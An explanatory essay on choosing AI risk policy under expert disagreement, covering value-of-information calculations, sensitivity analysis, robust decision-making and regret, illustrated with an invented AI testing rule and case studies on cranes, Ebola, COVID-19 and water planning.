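The choice of policy depends on whether anything would reduce the risk, and very little is known about that. Part of the debate is only about the size of the risk, as with the familiar question about p(doom). Another part is about effectiveness, such as the argument over whether a rule would drive developers abroad. Mengesha also says that most research has concentrated on improving preventive measures.

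The choice does not always depend on effectiveness either. If the published estimates of catastrophe applied to the invented accident, the sceptics (0.1%) and the superforecasters (0.38%) should reject the testing rule however well it works, and the concerned group (25%) should support it if it reduces the risk by more than 4%. Learning whether the rule reduces the risk by 15% or by 50% would not change any of these groups' recommendations, so the decision depends on which group is right about the danger. However, an adviser who puts the risk at 3% should support the rule if it reduces the risk by 50%, but not if it reduces it by 15%.

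The size of the risk also matters because it determines whether a government considers costly measures at all. No policy is worth more than the loss it might prevent. If an accident would cause a loss of 1,000 units, the expected loss is 100 units when its chance is 10%, but only 5 units when its chance is 0.5%. A measure costing 50 units would be worthwhile in the first case if it removed more than half the risk, but could not be worthwhile in the second. The perceived size of the risk may also affect what is politically feasible. Mengesha reports that many researchers expect costly measures to become feasible only after a harmful incident or a near miss. Such an incident might persuade people that the danger is real, but it would not necessarily show them which measures work.

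The reply is correct but incomplete, because a harmful policy also does more damage when the risk is large. Suppose the testing rule raised the chance of the accident by a tenth. For an adviser who puts that chance at 0.5%, this would add half a unit to the average loss, on top of the 10 units the rule costs. It would add 10 units for an adviser at 10%, and 50 for one at 50%. Someone who wants to slow AI development because the danger is great therefore has a particularly strong reason to ask whether the extra time would reduce that danger.

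## What it would be worth to settle a dispute

Settling a dispute can be worth very little even when the two estimates fall on opposite sides of a flip point. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of the invented accident at 1.9% and another puts it at 2.1%. They should disagree about the testing rule, but a government that sides with the wrong adviser loses only half a unit on average. If the estimates were 0.5% and 10%, a government that wrongly rejected the rule would lose 40 units on average.

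The *value of information* is the expected gain from learning the answer to a question before choosing a policy. It is zero if no answer would change the choice. Suppose the government gives equal weight to 0.5% and 10%. The table shows the average saving minus the cost, in units.

| | Chance is 0.5% | Chance is 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule now | −7.5 | 40 | 16.25 |
| Do without the rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
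| Learn the answer, then choose | 0 | 40 | 20 |

Adopting the rule now is worth 16.25 units and choosing after learning the answer is worth 20, so settling the dispute is worth 3.75 units. The government would adopt the rule without the answer, so it gains from the answer only if the chance turns out to be 0.5%. The probability of that is one half, and the government would then avoid a net loss of 7.5 units.

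For advisers at 10% and 30%, settling the dispute is worth nothing. The rule has a net benefit of 40 units at the lower estimate and 140 at the higher one, so the government should adopt it whichever adviser is right. For advisers at 1.9% and 2.1%, the answer is worth a quarter of a unit. (Some forecasting studies use "value of information" for how far an answer would move someone's estimate of the risk, which is a different quantity.)

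### Perfect, partial and imperfect information

*Which uncertainty?* (Runge, Converse and Lyons, 2011), a paper on wildlife management, gives formulas for three versions of the calculation. Let *U*(*a*, *s*) be how well option *a* turns out if hypothesis *s* is true. E is an average that weights each hypothesis by its probability, and maxₐ is the result of the best option.

The expected value of perfect information is the average result of choosing after learning which hypothesis is true, minus the best average result of choosing now:

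E[maxₐ *U*(*a*, *s*)] − maxₐ E[*U*(*a*, *s*)]

In the example, this is 20 − 16.25 = 3.75. *Value of Information* (2017), a statistics paper on research design, points out that no study could be worth more than this amount.

The expected value of partial information is the average result of choosing after learning the answer to one question, *q*, while everything else stays uncertain, minus the best average result of choosing now:

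E[maxₐ E[*U*(*a*, *s*) | *q*]] − maxₐ E[*U*(*a*, *s*)]

Suppose the government is unsure whether the chance of the accident is 10% or 3% and whether the rule's effectiveness is 50% or 15%, and considers all four combinations equally likely. Adopting the rule now is worth 11.125 units. Learning both answers first would add 1.375 units, 11 times the 0.125 that learning either one alone would add. If the government learns only that the chance is 3%, for example, the rule's average net benefit becomes −0.25, so dropping the rule gains only 0.25 units. Runge and colleagues warn that the values of separate answers rarely add up to the value of learning everything.

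The expected value of an imperfect study has the same form, with the study's result, *y*, in place of the true answer:

E[maxₐ E[*U*(*a*, *s*) | *y*]] − maxₐ E[*U*(*a*, *s*)]

Suppose a study tests whether the chance of the accident is 0.5% or 10%, but gives the right answer only 80% of the time. The study is worthless, because the government would adopt the rule whatever the result. Even if the result is 0.5%, there is a 20% probability that the true figure is 10%, and the rule's average net benefit is still 2 units. A study that is right 90% of the time is worth about 1.4 units, and one that is right 95% of the time about 2.6. A study can therefore be good science and shift everyone's estimate of the risk without being reliable enough to affect the decision.

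### Why a sensitivity analysis can flag the wrong question

Analysts usually look for important uncertainties through sensitivity analysis, changing one or two quantities at a time and watching the result. They may check how close a quantity is to its flip point, how much the result varies, or how often the preferred option changes. The value of information is the likelihood that the decision will change multiplied by how much the change would gain. Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, objected that these measures reflect the likelihood but not the gain.

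In *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, Felli and Hazen (1999) reworked a published analysis of treatments for a throat cancer. The best treatment was surgery followed by radiation, which gave patients an average of 108 extra quality-adjusted weeks of life. Using ordinary sensitivity analysis, the original analysts had found that the choice was sensitive to five quantities, most of all to how much combining the treatments improved survival. Felli and Hazen gave each quantity a probability distribution based on the ranges in the original paper, then used simulation to estimate what it would be worth to know each one exactly. None of the five was worth more than 1.2% of the 108 weeks, or about nine days. The quantity most worth knowing was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation alone, which the original analysts had not flagged.

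Learning every quantity at once would have added about six weeks. Felli and Hazen say their other work also found that conventional methods usually overstate how sensitive a decision is. The flip-point test has the same weakness, since it would flag the dispute between the advisers at 1.9% and 2.1%. It is still a useful first step because it needs no weights, and an analyst can then calculate the value of information for the disputes it flags.

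### Cranes that abandoned their nests

The calculation represents a panel's disagreement as a set of weighted hypotheses. Each hypothesis can be one expert's estimate or one computer model. The experts can also list rival explanations and divide the weight among them, as a panel did in a case that Runge and colleagues describe.

Conservationists had been releasing endangered whooping cranes to establish a new migratory population in the eastern United States. The adults survived well but failed to breed. By spring 2009, only three of 41 nests with eggs had hatched any chicks, and only one had produced a chick that fledged. Most failures happened because the parents abandoned the nest, and nobody knew why.

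During a four-day workshop at a wildlife refuge in Wisconsin, a panel of crane experts proposed 34 explanations and kept the eight they found most plausible. Each expert divided 40 points among the eight. Ten experts then predicted how well each of seven strategies would work under each explanation, and could revise their answers after seeing and discussing one another's. Runge and colleagues averaged the predictions and combined them into a single score from 0 to 1, with breeding success making up about 60%.

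Restoring meadows, to give the cranes more food, had the best average score, at 0.590. If the refuge could learn the true explanation before choosing a strategy, its expected score would rise 20%, to 0.707. More than half of that gain would come from finding out whether biting black flies were driving the birds off their nests, an explanation the experts gave a weight of 29%. If it was right, the best strategy would score 0.589 and restoring meadows only 0.373. That difference of 0.216, multiplied by 29%, contributes about 0.063 of the total gain of 0.117.

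The experts ranked a shortage of food at the refuge as the second most likely explanation, with a weight of 23%. Testing it accounted for less than 1% of the total gain, because restoring meadows was the best choice if the explanation was right and still the best on average if it was wrong. A question about human disturbance of the nests had a weight of only 10%, but settling it accounted for 32% of the gain because the answer could change the strategy.

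These results depend on some odd predictions. The experts' averaged figures implied that, even if black flies were to blame, killing them would work less well than no longer collecting eggs from nests that looked abandoned. Runge and colleagues could not tell whether the experts believed this or whether it came from fatigue, a misunderstanding of the question or the averaging. If it was a mistake and killing the flies was the best response, the value of settling the black fly question would fall from 0.063 to about 0.015, and human disturbance would become the most valuable question to settle.

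The refuge could also learn by trying a strategy and measuring the results. Restoring meadows was the best strategy on current knowledge, but it would reveal little about the cause. The refuge would learn most by leaving the eggs alone, unless it could measure the results very precisely. It reviewed its strategy every year, so it could try an informative strategy first and switch later. A government can do the same with AI only if it can reverse its policy and the experiment is safe.

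### Models with different forecasts and similar rankings

During the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, researchers published very different forecasts, and many people questioned whether the models were useful. In *Essential information* (2017), Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues asked whether the models favoured different responses. They rebuilt 37 published models and started each with ten infectious people in a population of 10,000. Without intervention, the models projected between 184 and 9,887 cases.

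Li and colleagues then compared five interventions, assuming that each would change what it targeted by 30%. Reducing transmission at funerals was the best intervention in 22 of the 37 models and among the best two in 29. Reducing transmission in the community was best in ten models and among the best two in 33. A health minister could have picked one of these two interventions without knowing which forecast was right.

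Li and colleagues gave each model equal weight and calculated that learning which one was right would reduce cases by 11%, or 3,266 of the 28,646 cases in the actual outbreak. Learning only how the model should be structured, especially whether it should represent hospitals and funerals separately, would provide 82% of that benefit, while learning only whether the outbreak would be small or large would provide 12%. The forecasts still mattered for deciding how many beds and staff to send.

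The figure for model structure may be too high. Models with no separate category for funerals cannot directly show what safer funerals would do, so Li and colleagues estimated the effect from models that have one. They acknowledge that such choices may have made the comparison less fair. The rankings also depend on the assumption that every intervention is equally effective. If community transmission could be cut by 50%, while the effect of the other interventions stayed at 30%, reducing community transmission would be the best option in 32 of the 37 models.

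A later study, *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control*, also treated the effectiveness of Ebola interventions as uncertain. It found that the right information could reduce the expected number of cases by more than half. The study also varied budgets and costs, so this result is not directly comparable with the 11%, but it suggests that an analysis that treats effectiveness as known can greatly understate the value of better information. An AI study would have the same problem if it asked experts only about the danger and not about how well interventions would work.

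Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, 16 teams used 17 models to compare four policies for reopening workplaces in a US county of about 100,000 people (Shea, Borchering and colleagues, 2023, *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*). The models' projections differed widely in size, but their rankings of the policies were generally consistent. Keeping workplaces closed for six months did best on infections, deaths and hospital admissions, and reopening at once did worst. In the combined results, the median number of infections was 8,527 with workplaces closed and 48,100 with them open.

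The models ranked the policies in the opposite order on days of workplace closure, and no policy did well on both health and closures. An official who cared only about health could have ignored the differences between the models, but one who also cared about closures would have needed to know how many infections each extra week of closure prevented, and the models disagreed about such numbers. Agreement on how policies rank for each goal is therefore not enough to settle which policy to choose when the goals conflict.

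Some of the disagreement between the teams came from a misunderstanding. In the first round, they gave very different figures for how long workplaces would stay closed under the policy of keeping them closed throughout, because they had counted from different dates. After a discussion led by an independent facilitator, their figures matched. Shea and colleagues held this discussion before combining the final projections, so the misunderstanding was not mistaken for a scientific dispute that research might settle.

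### Who sets the weights

Equal weights are convenient, but experts on AI risk would argue about them. The sceptics in the study Lohn cites would not accept that the concerned group's estimate was as likely to be right as their own. The choice of weights changes both what the government should do now and how much settling the dispute would be worth. The table gives the results for estimates of 0.5% and 10%.

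| Weight on 10% | Better option now | Value of settling the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | No rule | 0.4 |
| 10% | No rule | 4 |
| 15.8% | Tie | 6.3 |
| 50% | Rule | 3.75 |
| 90% | Rule | 0.75 |

An adviser who is certain of either estimate should see no value in a study, however much the two advisers disagree. The study is worth most to a government that is undecided between the policies. So it makes little sense to let the two sides of a dispute decide whether to fund research on it.

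Even without agreeing on weights, a government can conclude that a study costing 7 units is not worth buying, because no weights make the answer worth more than 6.3 units in this example. More generally, if the testing rule cannot make the danger worse, settling any dispute about the danger is worth at most 10 units, the cost of the rule, because a government that simply adopts the rule can waste no more than that. Research into the size of a risk is therefore worth relatively little when the precaution is cheap, but can be worth much more when it is expensive. This limit does not hold if the rule might backfire, because adopting it could then cost the government more than 10 units.

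Analysts have looked for ways to avoid choosing a single set of weights. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) extends the calculation to a set of probability distributions. The analyst can then report a range, although a wide range may not settle whether the government should pay for a study. *Value of information analysis for pandemic response*, a paper on intensive care planning at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, shows how much the starting assumptions matter. It used weights that favoured a severe outbreak to decide what to investigate first, because information had a large value under those weights, but investigating many of the individual scenarios was still worth nothing.

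Another approach is to rank the interventions under each model and combine the rankings with a voting rule. In two outbreak examples, *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* found that every voting rule tested picked the same interventions as averaging the models' projections, although adding biased models affected the rankings' reliability. Voting can help choose a policy, but the value of information can't be calculated from rankings alone, because it depends on how much better one option is than another.

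### Experts who are too sure

The calculation also goes wrong if experts leave out possibilities that would change the decision. Suppose every adviser puts the chance of the invented accident at 0.5% or 1%. They all reject the rule, so settling their dispute is worth nothing. If they should have allowed a 3% probability that the true chance is 30%, they would still be right to reject the rule for now, but learning the truth would be worth 4.2 units. That is more than it would be worth to settle the dispute between 0.5% and 10%, even though these advisers appear to agree about what to do.

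*The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) reviews evidence that such omissions are common. When people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer, the answer typically fell outside them 20% to 45% of the time. Weather forecasters do much better, partly because they make many similar forecasts and soon find out whether they were right, which is practice that people forecasting an AI catastrophe don't get.

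Hammitt and Shlyakhter examined how much overconfidence could matter, using 382 forecasts of US energy use in 1990 made three to seven years earlier. They imagined a planner whose losses grew with the square of the forecasting error. Judging by the actual errors, perfect information would have been 668 times as valuable to this planner as the forecasters' stated ranges implied, assuming those ranges described a normal distribution. Without 67 forecasts that had very large errors, the figure was about 15, which is still a large discrepancy. Both figures depend on assumptions about the planner's losses and what the published ranges meant.

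Overconfidence can make information look either more or less valuable than it is. Hammitt and Shlyakhter give the example of a policy that works well only if an uncertain quantity is close to its expected value. A decision-maker who recognises how uncertain the quantity is will choose a safer option and have little reason to expect research to change that choice. An overconfident one may overvalue research because they think it is quite likely to support the risky policy. For choices like the testing rule, where the benefit rises in proportion to the uncertain quantity, greater uncertainty around the same average never lowers the value of information and often raises it. If experts on AI risk are overconfident, calculations for such rules will tend to understate the value of research.

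Asking more experts helps only if they don't share blind spots. Shea and colleagues found that a single COVID-19 model typically captured less than half of the uncertainty in the combined results. But Hammitt and Shlyakhter note that experts who have read the same literature may add little to what one of them could have said alone. An analyst can guard against shared blind spots by adding a possibility that no expert proposed and checking how likely it would have to be to change the decision.

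### Questions that no study can answer in time

The question with the highest value of perfect information can be the wrong one to study. Hammitt and Shlyakhter illustrate this with a solvent that manufacturers once used to decaffeinate coffee. A regulator deciding whether to ban it is unsure how strongly it causes cancer (its potency), how much of it stays in the coffee and how much coffee people drink. Knowing the potency exactly would be worth 93% as much as knowing the overall risk exactly, and knowing the residue exactly would be worth 24% as much. But potency is hard to measure, and the residue is easier. With plausible measurement errors, a study of the residue would be worth almost 100 times as much as a study of potency.

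The equivalent in AI might be a dispute over whether systems far more capable than today's would resist human control. The answer could be worth a great deal, but experiments on existing systems may reveal too little about future ones to change a government's choice. A less valuable question that researchers can answer, such as whether a particular test detects known faults, may deserve funding first. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* also cautions that on some topics no experts know enough to make informed predictions. For those topics, the weights in the calculation are little more than guesses.

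The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. If the government cannot repeal the testing rule, an answer that arrives after adoption is worth nothing. If it can repeal the rule at no cost, the answer keeps part of its value. Suppose the costs and savings are spread evenly over ten years and the answer arrives after five. In the dispute between 0.5% and 10%, the answer is then worth about 1.9 units instead of 3.75, because the government can use it for only half the period. The government could keep the option of never adopting the rule by waiting for the answer, but waiting also has costs. Runge and colleagues left timing out of their crane calculations and warned that it could strongly affect the results, since restoring a meadow can take years. In AI, developers may also replace a generation of systems before researchers finish studying it.

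### Calculations for AI policy

A limited search found no published value-of-information calculation for a public policy on AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* estimates how much a society would give up to remove a risk of extinction, not how much it should pay to learn the size of that risk. The closest example is *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for companies deciding which AI trials to fund. It treats the value of perfect information as only an upper limit and values each trial's evidence by what that trial could reveal. For example, a company that runs an AI system alongside its normal work without using the output can count the system's errors but cannot see what benefits it would bring. The trial therefore has no value as evidence about benefits, though the company might still run it to learn about risks.

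A public version would need a list of policies, a set of rival hypotheses with weights, and a prediction of how each policy would turn out under each hypothesis. The crane experts produced all three, though imperfectly, in a four-day workshop and a follow-up round by email. An analyst who had only AI experts' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe would still have to ask them for the predictions.

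## Choosing when experts cannot agree on probabilities

An analyst needs a probability for each rival hypothesis to calculate the value of information, but experts on AI risk may never agree on those probabilities. A government can instead look for a *robust policy*, one that does acceptably well across the futures those experts consider plausible, even if it is not the best policy in any single future. Lempert, Popper and their colleagues at RAND developed robust decision-making, a method for finding such policies and working out which disputed assumptions would make them fail.

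### Agreeing on the decision first

Policy analysts usually settle the assumptions first, such as how likely a flood is, and then work out which option is best. In the World Bank working paper *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues (2014) argue that this order causes trouble when people disagree deeply, because everyone can see that the assumptions determine the answer and so they press for those that favour the option they already want.

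One example is a system to protect New Orleans from the strongest category of hurricane, which would cost about $20 billion. On standard assumptions, the benefits are worth $6 billion at a discount rate of 3% and $1.3 billion at 7%, so the system is not worth building. But if climate change and sinking land make such floods five times as likely over the century, the benefits at 3% rise to $23 billion. If a flood would also do three times as much damage as insurers estimate, they rise to $46 billion. At 7%, the benefits are only $4.8 billion even with both changes. If people have to agree on the discount rate, the likelihood of floods and the damage before discussing the system, they may never discuss it.

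Kalra and colleagues propose reversing the order, so that analysts test each option under everyone's assumptions before the parties discuss which option to choose. For example, a local government might be choosing among three plans for a forested river basin, with advice from four experts who disagree about future rainfall and demand for timber. The first plan is the best if one expert is right and the worst if another is. The other two plans perform nearly as well as the best one whichever expert is right, so the government can reject the first plan without deciding which expert to believe. People can also support the same plan for different reasons, just as advisers who put the chance of the invented accident at 5% and 50% can both support the testing rule.

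### How the analysis works

The parties first list the available policies, their goals and the assumptions in dispute, and choose a model that connects them. Analysts then test each policy against hundreds or thousands of combinations of the assumptions and record how well it does. They look for a short description of the combinations in which a policy fails. The parties use that description to revise the policy or propose a new one, and the analysts repeat the tests. The process ends when the parties settle on a policy whose remaining weaknesses they can accept.

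*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020), a philosophical assessment of the method, describes an early example. In 2000, David Robalino and Robert Lempert asked whether governments should subsidise low-emission technology as well as tax carbon. They compared a tax, a subsidy and both together in a simulation where businesses choose energy technologies and learn from one another.

Robalino and Lempert could not pin down many of the simulation's inputs, so they used a search program to pick 1,611 varied combinations that fitted economic theory and past data. Every combination reproduced the previous 50 years of economic history, yet their projections of emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. The researchers then concentrated on the five assumptions that mattered most to the choice of policy. They found that the combined policy could beat the tax alone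 if businesses differed in their preferences and either the technology improved substantially as more businesses adopted it or businesses learned about it by using it. This gave people who disagreed about subsidies in general a narrower question to debate. Because the 1,611 combinations were only a sample, the researchers finally searched the remaining possibilities for counterexamples.

### Finding the assumptions that separate success from failure

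Suppose experts disagree about both the chance of the accident and the effectiveness of the invented testing rule. The table shows the rule's average saving minus its cost, in units, for 16 combinations of their answers.

| Chance of the accident | Effectiveness 5% | Effectiveness 15% | Effectiveness 50% | Effectiveness 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −9.75 | −9.25 | −7.5 | −6 |
| 3% | −8.5 | −5.5 | 5 | 14 |
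| 10% | −5 | 5 | 40 | 70 |
| 30% | 5 | 35 | 140 | 230 |

The rule does worse than no rule in seven of the 16 cases. *Scenario discovery* is the search for a short description of failures like these. A person can do it by eye with 16 cases, but analysts use statistical programs when there are thousands of cases and dozens of assumptions. These programs search for a few assumptions, and a range of values for each, that together pick out most of the failures and few of the successes.

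Lempert (2017), in *Scenarios Emergent!*, lists three measures for comparing descriptions: coverage, density and interpretability. *Coverage* is the share of all the failures that fit the description. *Density* is the share of the cases fitting the description that are failures. Interpretability is how easily people can understand the description and use it. Here are four ways to describe the seven failures:

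| Description | Cases that fit | Failures among them | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chance is 0.5% | 4 | 4 | 57% | 100% |
| The chance is 3% or lower | 8 | 6 | 86% | 75% |
| The chance is 3% or lower and effectiveness is 15% or lower | 4 | 4 | 57% | 100% |
| The chance is 0.5%, or it is 3% and effectiveness is 15% or lower | 6 | 6 | 86% | 100% |

A government that relied on a description with low coverage would be surprised by the failures that the description omits. A description with low density would make it worry about many cases in which the policy works. The last description in the table scores at least as well as the others on both measures, but it is the hardest to remember. With dozens of assumptions, a description that captured every failure might be too complicated to help anyone decide.

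The assumptions in a good description are decision cruxes if another available policy would do better in the cases it describes. The testing rule meets this condition, because the government would do better without it in all seven failures. If every available policy failed in those cases, the government would still learn of the danger from the description, but finding out whether the assumptions hold might not change its choice.

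The cruxes can include assumptions that hardly anyone has been debating. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the US Congress offered insurers a federal guarantee against losses from very large terrorist attacks if they sold terrorism cover. When Congress considered renewing the guarantee in 2007, the Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office both expected it to cost taxpayers money. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe how RAND tested the question with thousands of combinations of 17 assumptions. The two that most affected whether the guarantee saved money were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the amount a future Congress would pay uninsured property owners. The two agencies had assumed that Congress would pay these owners nothing. At almost any other level of compensation, renewal would have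 saved taxpayers money. Congress renewed the guarantee, and Lempert and colleagues say the analysis contributed significantly to the debate, though they are describing their own institute's work.

### A water plan that sceptics of climate change accepted

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, adopted a 25-year plan in 2005 that relied on using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water. The plan did not consider climate change. The available climate models' projections for winter rain and snow in the region ranged from a 19% decrease to an 8% increase.

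In 2007 RAND helped the agency test the plan in 200 cases, each with different assumptions about factors such as the climate, the cost of imported water and the agency's ability to carry out its plan. The agency counted the plan as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of water shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. The plan failed in about 120 cases. Only three of the six uncertain factors mattered, and they led to high costs only in combination: precipitation declined by at least 10%, the share of it soaking into the region's aquifers declined by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imports more than expected.

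Analysts then compared the plan with several alternatives, including *trigger policies*, in which a government commits now to act later if a specified warning sign appears. The agency would compare projected supply and demand every five years and take further action if the gap exceeded a preset limit. Adding only this commitment to the 2005 plan reduced failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and the storage of surplus water for dry years. This version failed in 25 cases. Carrying out every improvement on the list immediately would have removed almost all the failures, but it would have been harder to do.

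According to Lempert and colleagues, the analysis helped the agency build a consensus for the plan, including among people who doubted climate change. Doubters had less reason to object to a plan that would add some measures only if shortages appeared. The evidence for this consensus comes from the analysts, and agreement on a plan does not show that the plan worked. The figures also don't show how likely failure was. A plan that fails in 25 of 200 cases has a 12.5% chance of failing only if all the cases are equally likely, which the analysts did not claim.

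### Comparing policies by their regret

Counting failures gives a narrow miss the same weight as a disaster. An analyst can account for the size of a mistake by calculating a policy's *regret*, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best policy for that future. The table shows each option's regret, in units, when the chance of the invented accident is 0.5% and when it is 10%, assuming as usual that the testing rule halves that chance.

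| | Regret if the chance is 0.5% | Regret if the chance is 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Do without the rule | 0 | 40 | 40 |

A government that wants to minimise its largest regret should adopt the rule, and it does not need to decide how likely either estimate is to be right.

A government that maximises expected value might choose differently. If it gives the higher estimate a weight of 10%, the average regret is 6.75 units with the rule and 4 units without it, so it should do without the rule. The option with the lowest average regret always has the highest expected value, and its average regret equals the value of settling the dispute. The two options tie when the higher estimate has a weight of 15.8%, and the two approaches disagree only below that weight.

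Advisers who cannot agree on the weight may still agree that it is more than 15.8%. Analysts can therefore leave probabilities until the end, when they know which ones matter. In a study of the Colorado River, they grouped more than 24,000 futures into scenarios by how drastic a response each would require. Lempert shows a map from this work that readers can use to find the strategy that suits their own view of how likely two of the scenarios are.

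Kalra and colleagues describe how a US and Canadian board followed the same order when it reviewed the rules for releasing water from Lake Superior. Experts first specified which lake levels would be unacceptable, and analysts found the climates that would produce those levels under each set of rules. The analysts estimated how plausible those climates were only after that. Climate models, historical records and expert opinion supported different figures, so the analysts gave ranges, and board members could rely on the sources they trusted. Two sets of rules did best over a wide range of climates, but both failed in some quite plausible ones. The board recommended pairing the new rules with a programme for adjusting them later.

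A robust policy can also waste money. Kalra and colleagues compare a crop that gives a steady yield in any weather with one that yields more in normal weather and fails otherwise. A farmer with insurance or savings may do better with the second crop, despite a few bad years, but a farmer whom a few bad harvests would ruin is better off with the first. Governments can recover from many bad policy decisions, but not from one that leads to an irreversible catastrophe.

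### Is robustness a good reason to choose a policy?

Robust decision-making is mainly a way of exploring a decision, and Lempert and his colleagues have written that it doesn't identify the best strategy. But they tend to recommend policies that perform satisfactorily over a wide range of futures, an approach they call robust satisficing. Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether this is good advice.

Acting on a best guess can be risky when the evidence fits many different probabilities, because the policy that is best according to one of them may be disastrous according to most of the others. Mogensen and Thorstad treat the probability estimates that fit the evidence as members of a committee. Some decision rules give one or two members too much power. One rule allows any policy that is best according to at least one member, and another judges each policy only by the forecast of the member most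 pessimistic about it.

Robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which each committee member votes for every policy it finds acceptable and the policy with the most votes wins. Suppose 40% of the committee prefers a carbon tax and 60% prefers combining the tax with a subsidy. If there are two versions of the combined policy and members vote only for their favourite, the 60% may split evenly between the versions, and the tax wins. With approval voting, members who like one version can also vote for the other. This is useful in policy analysis because an official can divide almost any proposal into several versions.

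The advantage holds only if "acceptable" means meeting a fixed standard. If it means having low regret, as it usually does in robust decision-making, adding a third option can change which of the first two is acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard for catastrophic risks in any case. A policy that leads to disaster has no regret if every available alternative would have led to the same disaster.

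A policy can meet a fixed standard yet do worse than another policy in every future. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating the standard as a minimum and using other grounds to choose among the policies that meet it. They add that approval voting might be worse than voting methods that need no standard of acceptability. They reach no firm conclusion about robust satisficing.

Another objection is that counting futures may rely on the probabilities that the method was meant to avoid. In the table of 16 cases, the testing rule beats having no rule in nine. Suppose the analyst adds rows for chances of 0.1% and 0.2%. The rule fails in all eight new cases, so it now succeeds in nine of 24, although nobody has learned anything about the accident. A count like this is a reason to prefer one policy only if the cases are about equally likely.

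Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply. If analysts count probability estimates instead of futures, and the evidence is too thin to make any single estimate correct, then the share of estimates that favour a policy is not the probability of anything. They are unsure how persuasive this reply is, partly because advocates of the method often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists. They find the objection harder to answer when analysts count futures, since exactly one future will happen.

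Evidence from practice doesn't settle the matter. Mogensen and Thorstad consider the method too new to have a track record, particularly for decisions whose effects take decades to appear. Lempert reports an experiment in which people managed a simulated fishery using software that showed them either scenarios or forecasts. Those who saw scenarios chose robust strategies more often and paid more attention to bad outcomes. This is evidence that presentation affects people's choices, but only someone who already thinks robust strategies are better would count the change as an improvement.

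### Who decides which futures are plausible

Minimising the largest regret avoids the problem of counting, because adding many similar futures makes no difference. However, a single extreme future can determine the choice. In the regret table, the government adopts the rule because someone considers a 10% chance of an accident plausible. If the highest plausible estimate were 3%, the largest regret would be 5 units without the rule and 7.5 units with it, so the government should not adopt it. The choice changes when the highest plausible estimate reaches 3.5%.

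An opponent of the rule could use the same approach by persuading the analyst to add a future in which the rule backfires and raises the chance of an accident from 10% to 15%. Adopting the rule in that future would cause 60 units of regret, more than the 40 units from wrongly doing without it, so the recommendation would reverse. The opponent would only have to show that this future belongs on the list, not that it is likely. People who want a particular recommendation can therefore press for the futures that favour it, as they would otherwise have done with probabilities.

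Analysts can limit this by excluding futures that conflict with the evidence, as Robalino and Lempert did when they required every combination to reproduce 50 years of history. But the remaining range may be too narrow. Kalra and colleagues warn that climate models share assumptions and probably errors, so the differences between them understate the uncertainty. They advise testing projects outside the models' range. Advanced AI has much less history to check against, so it is harder to justify excluding very low or very high estimates of the risk.

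An analyst can instead report how far the range would have to extend to change the choice, such as to 3.5% in the example. A government could then ask whether to take a higher estimate seriously, or whether the rule could credibly backfire. The method is more convincing for finding decision cruxes than for choosing a policy, because the cruxes are still informative to people who reject the analyst's range.

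### Proposals for AI

A limited search found proposals to use robust decision-making for AI policy, but no completed study. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a two-part series on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduces the methods to AI governance researchers and discusses how to apply them there. Another proposal is for an open-source model that would generate tens of thousands of futures, including events such as a blockade of Taiwan, where companies make many of the chips used in AI. Think tanks could adapt the model to test their own policy ideas, but organisations using the same model might all overlook the same danger.

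*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that relying on predictions in a period of rapid change can undermine trust and lead to poor decisions. Lempert wants experts to work with decision-makers and the public to find robust solutions, using several models instead of one. The abstract makes this case for public policy in general and does not mention AI.

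The main obstacle to a study of AI policy is probably building the model. In California, RAND could build on an established software platform for water planning, and the disputes were mostly about which numbers to enter. A model of AI policy would need to represent how developers respond to a rule, whether tests find dangerous faults, and whether restrictions in one country move development to others. Experts disagree about how these things work as well as about the numbers, so analysts would need to test policies in several rival models.

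A first study could be much smaller than a simulation of the whole industry. Analysts could take one proposed rule, ask experts on each side what ranges of risk, cost and effectiveness they consider plausible, and calculate the result for every combination, as in the table of 16 cases. They could then see whether the experts' ranges cross a flip point.

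## How the available options determine which disagreements matter

When a government gains or loses an option, that can change whether resolving a dispute would alter its decision, even if no one changes their estimate of the risk.

### Milder and more extreme options

So far the government has been choosing between the invented testing rule and no rule. Suppose it also has two other options, both invented. A milder rule would cover only the most capable systems, cost 2 units and reduce the risk by 40%. A ban on advanced systems would cost 100 units and remove the risk entirely. The table shows each option's average saving minus its cost, in units. Having no rule always scores zero.

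| Chance of the accident | Milder rule | Testing rule | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | −5 | −90 |
| 3% | 10 | 5 | −70 |
| 5% | 18 | 15 | −50 |
| 10% | 38 | 40 | 0 |
| 30% | 118 | 140 | 200 |

An adviser who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 3% should disagree about the testing rule if the only alternative is no rule. If the milder rule is also available, both should prefer it, so the government can choose without knowing which of them is right.

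Adding the milder rule also divides advisers who used to agree. The advisers at 5% and 10% both preferred the testing rule to no rule, but the one at 5% should now switch to the milder rule. This new disagreement matters little, because choosing the wrong rule would make the outcome only 2 or 3 units worse.

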